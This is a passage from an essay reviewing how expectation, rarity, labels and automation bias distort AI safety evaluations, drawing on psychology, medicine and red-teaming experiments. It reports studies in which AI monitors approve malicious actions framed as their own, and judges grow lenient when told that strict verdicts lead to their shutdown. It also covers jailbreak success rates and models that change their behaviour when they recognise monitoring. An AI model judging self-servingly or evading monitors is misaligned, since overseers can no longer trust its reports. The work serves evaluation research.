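where z⁺ is the chance that a test proves the tester wrong in a situation where they predicted danger, and z⁻ is the same chance in a situation where they predicted none. If p is 1%, z⁺ is 99 times z⁻. For instance, suppose Heron is dangerous in 1% of situations, and its evaluators flag 1% of situations and are right about half of those. A test in a flagged situation then proves them wrong 50% of the time, and a test anywhere else proves them wrong about 0.5% of the time.

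This is a good defence of positive testing, but it treats both kinds of mistake as equally important. Tests in flagged situations can reveal false alarms but not missed dangers. In this example, half of Heron's dangerous situations are among the 99% that nobody flagged, and the evaluators would need about 200 random tests there to find one. Klayman and Ha accept that the choice of test should depend on which mistake is worse. They say a personnel director who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seemed good, while a doctor facing a serious infectious disease should check the patients who tested negative. Like the doctor, AI evaluators usually have more to fear from a missed danger than from a false alarm.

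Evaluators can find what they missed with less effort by starting from known failures and checking whether the threat model predicted them. In the same example, half of the known failures would fall outside its predictions, so checking one is about 100 times as likely to reveal a gap as running a random test in an area the threat model didn't flag. This assumes that the known failures are typical, which they rarely are.

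Rewording the task can also help. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which experimenters labelled each set of numbers DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fit the rule. Participants did much better, even though they tested fewer cases outside their hypothesis about DAX. They treated MED as a separate rule and ran positive tests on it too. Heron's evaluators could similarly write down a theory of when Heron is safe and test it directly.

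*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This gives some reason to have one person write the threat model and another test it, although the study used a number puzzle, which is very different from a test plan.

Software testing is closer to AI evaluation. If a specification states that a phone-number field accepts digits, a tester may enter digits, which is consistent with the specification, or a plus sign, which the specification doesn't mention. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three replications and found that people designed significantly more tests of the consistent kind. The 2017 survey *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*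 lists studies that link confirmation bias in testing with more defects in finished products.

Designing mostly consistent tests is not necessarily a mistake, because testers do need to check that the field accepts digits. Salman and colleagues measured which tests people designed, which does not show how many faults they would have missed. AI evaluators probably face a harder problem. A phone-number field has a short specification, so a tester can see its limits, but nobody can write down everything a general-purpose model should and should not do.

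The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The original Oulu experiment, which gave some students 30 minutes and others 60, found no clear increase in confirmatory testing under pressure, but the four experiments together did. Results also differed between sites, and Salman and colleagues could not identify why. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites experiments from other fields in which deadlines made criminal investigators rely more on their existing beliefs and strengthened confirmation bias in legal judgements. It would be reasonable to worry about evaluators who have only a few days before a release, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

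### Missing what is rare

Evaluators can follow a good test plan and still miss the important result when they read the output. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task somewhat like baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

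Researchers have since repeated this many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They used signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from other things) from their threshold (how suspicious something must look before they report it). Rarer targets raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) but had no clear effect on sensitivity.

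A change in threshold alone can produce the misses. Suppose targets look more suspicious than harmless items by 2.5 standard deviations on average. An observer whose threshold is halfway between the two misses 11% of targets and raises false alarms on 11% of harmless items. If the observer becomes more reluctant to report and the threshold rises by 0.75 standard deviations, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%, even though the observer can still distinguish targets from harmless items as well as before.

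Whether this reluctance is sensible depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 1% of items are targets and both errors are equally bad, the threshold that minimises total errors would miss 72% of the targets, and by that standard people in these experiments are arguably too eager to report things. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold goes back to the halfway point. An analyst who handles hundreds of harmless alerts from Heron may adjust to how rare real trouble is without considering how much worse a miss would be.

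Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, probably because people kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. In some tasks where people categorize single items without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start to include borderline cases they would have left out before. A monitoring team that investigates every alert and finds nothing might therefore become less watchful, while a team that never learns the outcome might start to flag trivial things. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments was watching an AI model.

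Caruso and colleagues also found signs that the published effect is too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Most of the studies used target rates between 2% and 5%, but dangerous behaviour by a deployed model could be much rarer. The effect did not clearly differ between professionals and novices.

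Miss rates from the field can be higher, but they are harder to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from 2015 press reports about undercover US government testers, who got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers were trying to avoid detection, so the figure reflects their skill as well as the rarity of weapons. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect of rarity in cybersecurity when they asked people to handle emails, only a few of which were malicious.

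Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tested changes such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. The failure of paired searching suggests that a second analyst may not catch what the first one missed, although the pairs in that experiment worked side by side on the same task, and independent reviewers might do better.

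AI monitoring differs from these tasks in ways that could help. People can reread a log as often as they like, whereas a baggage screener has a queue waiting. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, and a program that scans logs should not have such lapses. But people still have to set the program's threshold, and they may raise it for the same reasons a tired analyst would. Unlike a weapon in a suitcase, a model that can recognise monitoring may also change its behaviour.

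### Missing what nobody is looking for

People can also overlook something large and obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search sets of CT images for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

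In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) put a gorilla into a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They attribute this to the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant information. The usual objection to the radiologist result is similar, that the radiologists lost nothing by ignoring the gorilla because it had no medical relevance. This argument may be right for fingerprints, where analysts already know which details matter. AI evaluators often don't know, because a strange detail in a transcript may be the first sign of a problem that is missing from the threat model.

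The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on the subject, some of which tested whether people noticed unexpected but medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that radiologists who have spotted one abnormality can become less likely to notice others. Similarly, an evaluator who finds reward hacking in a long transcript might be more likely to miss a data leak further down.

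Evaluators mostly read text, which differs from looking at an image. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested how well physicians detect anomalies in text by asking them to interpret four written radiology reports. One report contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and the researchers compared how often physicians detected each. Evaluation teams could easily copy this method by planting an odd event in a batch of transcripts before the usual reviewers read them.

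One night in July 2017, the crew of Air Canada flight 759 nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. The airport had closed one of its two parallel runways and turned off that runway's lights. The pilots expected to see two runways, so they mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the open one. They came within about 60 feet of the ground before climbing away. The US National Transportation Safety Board cited expectation bias in its 2018 report and noted that the pilots had not taken in a notice about the closure before the flight.

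The investigators could reconstruct what the pilots probably expected, but they had no comparison crew that had read the notice. They also knew how the approach had ended, which creates a risk of hindsight bias, and they identified other causes, including fatigue. The pilots had seconds to correct their understanding of the airport, whereas evaluators can usually stop and think. The notice is perhaps the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because the correct information was available but did not change what the crew looked for.

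### Relying on an automated aid

Evaluators increasingly rely on programs to do the first round of searching. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on how people use such aids. They describe complacency, where people check an automated system too little, mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and automation bias, where people either follow an imperfect aid's bad advice or miss problems it failed to flag. They found that both affect experts as well as novices, and that automation bias can also affect teams. They concluded that practice does not easily remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

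In one line of experiments, people missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A monitor that has been right for months could therefore weaken human checking more than one that visibly makes mistakes. Participants in these experiments usually did several tasks at once in a flight simulation. An engineer who receives monitoring alerts between other duties is in much the same position, but an analyst who reviews AI logs full-time has fewer distractions.

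An aid can also reinforce a belief that its user already holds. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, with advice from an AI system. They were more likely to follow its advice when it matched their own mistaken estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, contrary to what the researchers had expected from the studies of investigators and jurors. If Heron's evaluators think it harmless and use a monitor they have tuned on the same assumption, they should expect the monitor to agree with them, and that agreement is poor evidence that Heron is safe.

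### Interpreting what one has found

Some of the best evidence on interpretation comes from medicine. Assessors in randomised trials often have to judge whether a patient has improved, and they may judge more generously if they know the patient received the new treatment. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials in which blinded assessors (who did not know which treatment each patient had received) and unblinded assessors had rated the same outcome. Comparing the two sets of ratings removes most other differences, because the patients and treatments are the same.

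Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives their result as a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). So if blinded assessors found that a treatment made no difference, unblinded assessors would on average report that it cut the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. For outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* says that earlier reviews put the exaggeration at 27% to 68% across different types of outcome.

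The effect depends on how much room the assessor has for judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also pooled four analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01, which is no effect. But those analyses compared different trials, which could have differed in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, also found signs of exaggeration when it compared different trials, but rated that evidence as low certainty. It rated the evidence from studies that compared assessors within the same trial as moderate certainty.

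AI evaluations have both objective and subjective outcomes. A program can check whether an agent retrieved the protected file on a cyber range, so opinions of the agent don't affect the result. But somebody has to judge whether a half-compliant reply counts as harmful, or whether an odd command was sabotage or a bug. The medical results suggest that expectations matter most in such judgments, whether the judge is a person or an AI model that knows the name of the model it is judging. The direction of the error may differ, since a doctor usually hopes that a treatment works, while an evaluator might hope for a clean result or an impressive discovery. Blinding is an obvious remedy to try because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical method reliably corrects for this sort of bias afterwards.

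Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had judged years earlier, along with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a firm alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. The experiment was small, with six examiners and four changed decisions out of 24. Some of those decisions might have changed anyway, because examiners disagree with one another and with their own past decisions even without a misleading story, as *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* notes.

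Dror and Greg Hampikian found a larger difference with DNA. In a real rape case, the original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others. They concluded that they could not exclude a particular man as a contributor to a mixture of several people's DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, 12 excluded the man and four called the evidence inconclusive. The comparison was not randomised, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, but ordinary inconsistency between analysts probably doesn't explain so wide a gap.

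Irrelevant information that makes forensic examiners readier to declare a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person, according to a statistical model in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. William Thompson fitted the model to data on the accuracy of fingerprint examiners. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* uses it to answer a persistent counterargument from some forensic scientists, who say that background information makes examiners more accurate. They reason that innocent people confess less often than guilty ones, so an examiner who takes a confession into account should be right more often. But a court has usually heard about the confession already. If the confession also influenced the examiner, the court counts it twice while believing that it has two independent pieces of evidence.

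The same thing can happen with Heron. The analyst who closed the alert about its strange connection relied on the clean break-in test. That was reasonable, because a sound test would be a good reason to doubt the alert. But managers who later read that Heron passed its test and that an analyst found no problem behind the alert will probably treat these as separate reassurances.

In the signal detection example, when an analyst with the halfway threshold dismisses an alert, the odds that the alert was real fall by a factor of about 8.5. With the raised threshold, they fall by a factor of only 3.2. Both analysts write "no issue found", so a manager who doesn't know what the analyst expected can't tell which factor to use.

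## Controlled experiments with AI: instructions, threat models and model names

Testing how a briefing affects human red teams requires a new team for each version of the briefing. Such tests are much easier with AI agents, because an experimenter can run the same attacker dozens of times with no memory of earlier runs, changing only its instructions. An experimenter can also have AI judges score the same reply when it is attributed to different models. These experiments resemble AI evaluation more closely than a search for lung nodules does, and AI models now do much of the evaluation work. The experiments are weaker evidence about human evaluators, who may depart from a briefing or argue with it.

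### Forty-five sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises, 38 manual and 190 automated. They sorted the differences among the instructions into thirteen dimensions. Some describe the text of the instructions, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. Others describe the exercise, including the participants' expertise, the actions they must avoid and the scoring. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may share almost none of these properties. The review covers only public accounts, some of which mention red-teaming without giving the instructions.

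Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human red teams, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and AISI. An AI model rewrote each set for every combination of three harms (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The broad versions for physical harm named only that harm, the middle versions named loss of life, and the narrow versions added instructions for making a particular poison.

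An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. Feffer and colleagues aimed every prompt at five target models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks, but technical failures left 20,812 valid results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply out of 10, with 6 or more counting as a success.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
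|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The rise at the narrow end of the bottom row comes entirely from psychological harm, so it doesn't support giving very specific instructions for every harm. For the other two harms, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became narrower. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.1% and 5.3% with the more detailed ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger triggers the model's refusals. If so, evaluators who ask directly about the danger they fear most may run into the model's strongest safeguards and miss weaker ones against related dangers.

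Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Success rates were higher with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%).

These last comparisons are much weaker evidence than the table. Feffer and colleagues assigned only the harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so comparing instructions with and without examples means comparing templates that also differ in many other ways. The researchers repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model, first as attacker and then as target, and saw the same patterns. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one small attacker, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples from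 the templates' other differences, because the frontier model started from the same five templates.

### Whether coverage is a design decision

Feffer and colleagues base their conclusion about coverage partly on a comparison of how much the choice of harm and the choice of target model affect an attack's success. Their statistical model gives each harm and each target its own shift in the log-odds of success, with a standard deviation of 0.214 across harms and 0.273 across targets. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24 for harms (e^0.214) and 1.31 for targets (e^0.273). If attacks normally succeed 17% of the time, this raises the rate to about 20% for harms and 21% for targets. The choice of harm therefore seems to matter nearly as much as the choice of target.

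Both figures are rough because they come from only three harms and five targets, and another selection could easily have reversed their order. Most of the variation in attack success is also unrelated to either. The level of detail, length, examples and definitions together accounted for about 6% of the variation, and adding the harm, template and target raised this to about 10%.

The difference between harms also partly reflects the target models. The instructions determined where the attacker looked, but the targets' training affected what it found. If the targets resist requests for physical harm better than requests for psychological harm, that is a useful finding.

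A bigger problem is that success rate doesn't measure coverage. The lowest figure above is 5.1%, for GLM-5.2. At that rate, 100 independent attacks would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, so testers using even that wording would almost certainly have found the problem. Wording matters more in a small exercise. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 78% at a rate of 13.9% and 41% at 5.1%. A human red team with only an afternoon could miss a problem because of how someone phrased the briefing, while a large automated run probably wouldn't.

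A direct test of coverage would count the different kinds of harm that each set of instructions turned up, including kinds it didn't name. The main analysis counts successful attacks, so an attacker that exploited one weakness twenty times would score better than one that exploited ten weaknesses once each. Feffer and colleagues also argue more simply that an exercise can't show the absence of harms nobody told the red team to look for. This argument is hard to dispute and is the best reason to accept their conclusion. It would hold even if the 22,500 attacks had shown the same success rate for all 45 sets of instructions.

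The experiment estimates what happens after someone has written the instructions, but it did not vary anyone's beliefs about a model. An evaluator who thinks a model is harmless might write a narrow briefing or skip the examples, but this is an assumption. It is also an assumption that people would respond to the briefing as GLM-4.7-Flash did.

The absolute success rates also depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the prompt that tells an AI judge how to score. The measured rate of harmful replies from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation across models came from rewording that kept the prompt's structure and framing. That 24-point range is more than three times the gap between instructions with and without examples. Feffer and colleagues used the same judge and prompt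 throughout, so this shouldn't much affect their comparison of broad and narrow instructions. It could affect the comparison between harms if the judge was stricter about one kind than another.

### Where evaluators get their lists of harms

Evaluators often use someone else's list of harms. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of red-teaming prompts. Ten reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One practitioner spoke of an "inherited definition of toxicity". Another considered a dataset representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy. The interviewers noted that practitioners rarely questioned whether such a taxonomy was complete, much as the students with the shortened fault tree allowed too little for missing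 branches.

Practitioners who made their own choices relied on their sense of what matters. One filled a dataset mostly with requests for illegal suggestions because these seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer examples involving fake news about celebrities. A team building a test about social stigmas kept the ones that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the score would not know about them.

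Practitioners knew about some of the gaps they left open. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts, although practitioners pointed out that a model which refuses a request at first may comply later in a conversation. One said that computer scientists can't reliably judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate and that this requires professionals. None of the 22 had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science.

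All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so they may not resemble the teams that test frontier models before release. Interviews also reveal only the gaps that people know about, so they miss dangers that have never occurred to the interviewees.

Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that this leaves out the most valuable part of the older military practice, which was challenging the assumptions behind a plan. After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, for example, it set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to argue against the prevailing view. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to question a system from its conception onwards, including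 whether anyone should build it. They offer no data on whether this finds more problems, but Heron's evaluators could have benefited from someone assigned to question their certainty about break-ins.

### The gap between the list and the world

Gaikwad argues that a whole field can share an incomplete list, citing the history of cryptography and two cases from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, researchers reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

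The tests in these cases were sound for the people they included. Gaikwad says in every case the remedy came from outside the original group of evaluators. In cryptography, for example, people with other backgrounds thought of recovering a secret key from the time a calculation takes, or breaking a system by causing hardware errors. Gaikwad therefore wants AI to be evaluated by people whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

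The history makes this plausible, but Gaikwad chose the cases knowing how they ended, and nobody has counted the gaps that insiders found and closed quietly. The oximeter case also suggests that finding a gap is not enough, because a study documented the error in 2005 but did not prompt a fix.

In Gaikwad's small test with translated requests, 24 of the 35 unsafe replies came from the 125 requests that included supporting text, and 11 came from the 250 that did not. Gaikwad had also run 25 requests for copyrighted material in each language, but dropped them after noticing that the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting the Yoruba failures as good behaviour would have mistaken a lack of ability for a tendency to refuse.

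The requests described the same harms in every language, so the test found untested settings for listed harms but no harms missing from the list. An automated pipeline also found these settings in about two hours on a laptop, which seems to weaken the claim that automation cannot close the gap. Gaikwad would answer that the pipeline searched the other languages only because a person had thought to add them. To its credit, the paper names results that would refute its thesis. One would be an automated attacker that works from an English-centred list and finds harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. The small test doesn't attempt that comparison.

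### How much a clean result can prove

Even a good list leaves the question of how many clean results are enough. Kaur answers it with a calculation. Suppose a model's harm rate is either p or half of p. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds of the higher rate change by a factor of

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it is strong evidence if p is 1%, since it divides the odds by about 14. If p is 0.1%, the run multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A model that produces harm once in 100 prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. The chance rises to 59% for a model that does so once in 1,000 prompts, and to 95% at once in 10,000.

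Kaur applied this reasoning to eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven were large enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none was large enough at 0.1%. The calculation used only the size of each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed, so the audit can show how rare a harm has to be before these suites would usually miss it, but not what any suite did miss.

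The most relevant part for evaluators' beliefs is Kaur's rule for deciding how strong the evidence must be. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds of danger before the test. Release makes sense only if the result multiplies those odds by

τ = 1/(L × O)

or less. Suppose L is 100, a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has half that. From even odds, Kaur calculates that evaluators need 915 clean prompts. By the same formula, a team that starts with a 30% belief in danger needs 746, and a team that starts with 2% needs 142. The confident team can stop after about a fifth as much testing as the worried one, and both can truthfully report that they met the same standard. Kaur's proposed reporting form therefore asks evaluators to publish their prior odds and the value of L.

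The calculation treats prompts as independent, and they usually aren't. Two practitioners in the interviews complained that AdvBench and another popular dataset, BeaverTails, repeat similar requests in slightly different words. Kaur shows that if prompts come in families of 25 and replies within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about 29% as much information as it would with independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

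Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This finding is weaker than it may seem because the collection represents ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur accepts that the benchmark prompts might be quite close to what real attackers type.

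Finally, Kaur argues that a high attack success rate does not by itself make a red-team campaign a good test. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure reduces the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 9. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row reduce those odds by a factor of less than 8. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument applies directly to the experiment with 45 instruction sets. Adding examples may help an attacker get harmful replies from every model without making the test better at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones.

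To know how much evidence a failed campaign provides, evaluators need to run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. This would give them an estimate of d, the detection probability that Heron's evaluators had to guess. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability.

### The same output under another name

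A model's name may affect how an evaluator interprets its output. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed this among the biases of AI judges. An experimenter can test for it by changing the name on an output and keeping the text the same.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten blog posts and then judged all 30 with no names, true names or swapped names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Claude chose its own posts as best 47% of the time without names, 60% with true names, and 18% when its posts were labelled Gemini and ChatGPT's were labelled Claude. The names shifted choices of the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but quality ratings by at most 12. A small change in rating can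 flip a close contest, so the ratings are probably a better guide to how much the names affected the judges' opinions. The sample of 30 short posts is also small.

When a judge sees real model names, its scores may reflect both the models' reputations and a preference for itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of reputation by using labels that didn't name a model. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then judged selections labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". The selections contained none of the models' own writing, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. On a seven-point scale, selections scored about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of which model had made them, and all ten judges favoured the first label.

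Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) report seemingly conflicting results from a larger study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which eight models ranked one another's answers to 200 medical questions. On average, judges placed their own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. Hiding names therefore did not reduce self-preference in this setting, perhaps because judges respond to familiar style or reasoning.

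But this measure cannot detect the effect of a reputation that all the judges share. If every judge moved answers labelled Claude Opus 5 up by one place, the gap between Claude's ranking of its own answer and the other judges' ranking of it would stay the same, so the result is compatible with the strong effect of names on blog posts. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports that some judges gave particular models higher scores after learning their identity, but with only 10 to 15 items for each of several pairs of models, a few such shifts would occur by chance.

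People respond to labels too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping the labels on passages of literary imitation shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled human. AI judges also favoured the human label. The study compared human with AI authorship, so it is only indirect evidence about how evaluators treat models they trust and models they don't. Labels that state a verdict may have a stronger effect. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked AI models to assess plans for defending computer networks and found that a poor plan labelled "optimal" could rank above good ones. An analyst who passes on an alert with the note "probably a misconfigured tool" is also attaching a verdict.

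### Experiments that used safety judgements

None of the experiments with model names asked judges whether an output was harmful. The closest is *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in which models rated the safety of a medical chatbot that supposedly ran on either the judge itself or a competitor. Some judges were also given false information about their own identity. However, the judges saw only a description of the chatbot and none of its output.

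*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) collected safety judgements on real outputs, varying whether they were presented as the judge's own rather than varying the model's name. Ten models rated the risk of computer code and of actions such as forwarding confidential emails. Telling a model that it had written the code made very little difference, but placing the code or action in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn had a large effect. In one setting, this placement made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own previous action.

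The weak effect of plain statements is a reason for caution about the blog post and story ingredient results, because a label that changes opinions of style may have much less effect on judgments of whether code is dangerous. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest when models judged actions they had actually just taken, and much weaker or absent for actions by others. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources could therefore overestimate how reliable it will be when it monitors itself.

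Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, varied what they told three AI judges about the consequences of their verdicts. The judges labelled 1,520 fixed replies as safe or unsafe. Some prompts included a message that low scores would lead to the model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of users. With each of these messages, every judge labelled fewer of one benchmark's subtly harmful replies unsafe. The share fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points, with the largest drop from 33.1% to 23.3%.

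Gupta and colleagues also report leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, but they inflate that total by counting comparisons with no change as lenient. The consistent fall on subtly harmful replies is more convincing. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone checking that reasoning for this bias would probably have missed it. Human evaluators often know that a release depends on their verdict, but the experiment can't show whether they react the same way.

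AI judges also have their own assumptions about what counts as safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their assumptions. Suppose a customer forbids Heron to open outside connections. A judge that treats such connections as normal for a coding agent may keep passing them even after the evaluators add the customer's rule to its prompt.

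Researchers could test how a model's reputation affects safety judgements by reusing the 1,520 replies that Gupta and colleagues used and replacing the message about consequences with the name of a trusted or distrusted model. Human evaluators could judge a sample of the same replies, which would also show whether AI judges can reasonably stand in for them.

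## Repeated tests: when a second team finds more ability than the first

Researchers can also look for missed dangers by having a second team repeat the same tasks on a model that has already been tested, but with different tools, prompts, numbers of attempts or time limits. If the model does better, the difference is an estimate of what the first set-up missed. Such a retest is a severe check on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a single success by the second team can refute it.

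The comparison is only clean if both teams use the same model, tasks and scoring. Many headline figures break one of these conditions.

### Meta's test and Google's re-test

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta tested whether language models could exploit software flaws in *CyberSecEval 2*. They generated small programs with planted flaws and asked each model for an input that would trigger them. In the buffer overflow tests, a program copies the input into a space that may be too small for it, and the model has to find an input that spills over and changes a neighbouring value. The model got half a point for changing the value and a full point for moving it into a required range.

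Bhatt and colleagues wanted tests that the best models could solve some of the time, and wrote that solving them reliably would indicate a significant breakthrough. They ran each model with its default settings and averaged its score over several attempts. On buffer overflows, most models scored zero and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. They concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

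Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated two of the tests. They thought Meta's version was unrealistically hard, because it gave the model the source code and required an answer with no written reasoning. Their system, Naptime, let a model form a guess, try it and revise it, as human security researchers do. The model could reason in writing, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked each result, so the model could make many attempts and get credit for its best one.

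The table gives the scores for GPT-4 Turbo. In the memory corruption tests, the model has to make a program crash.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, loophole removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
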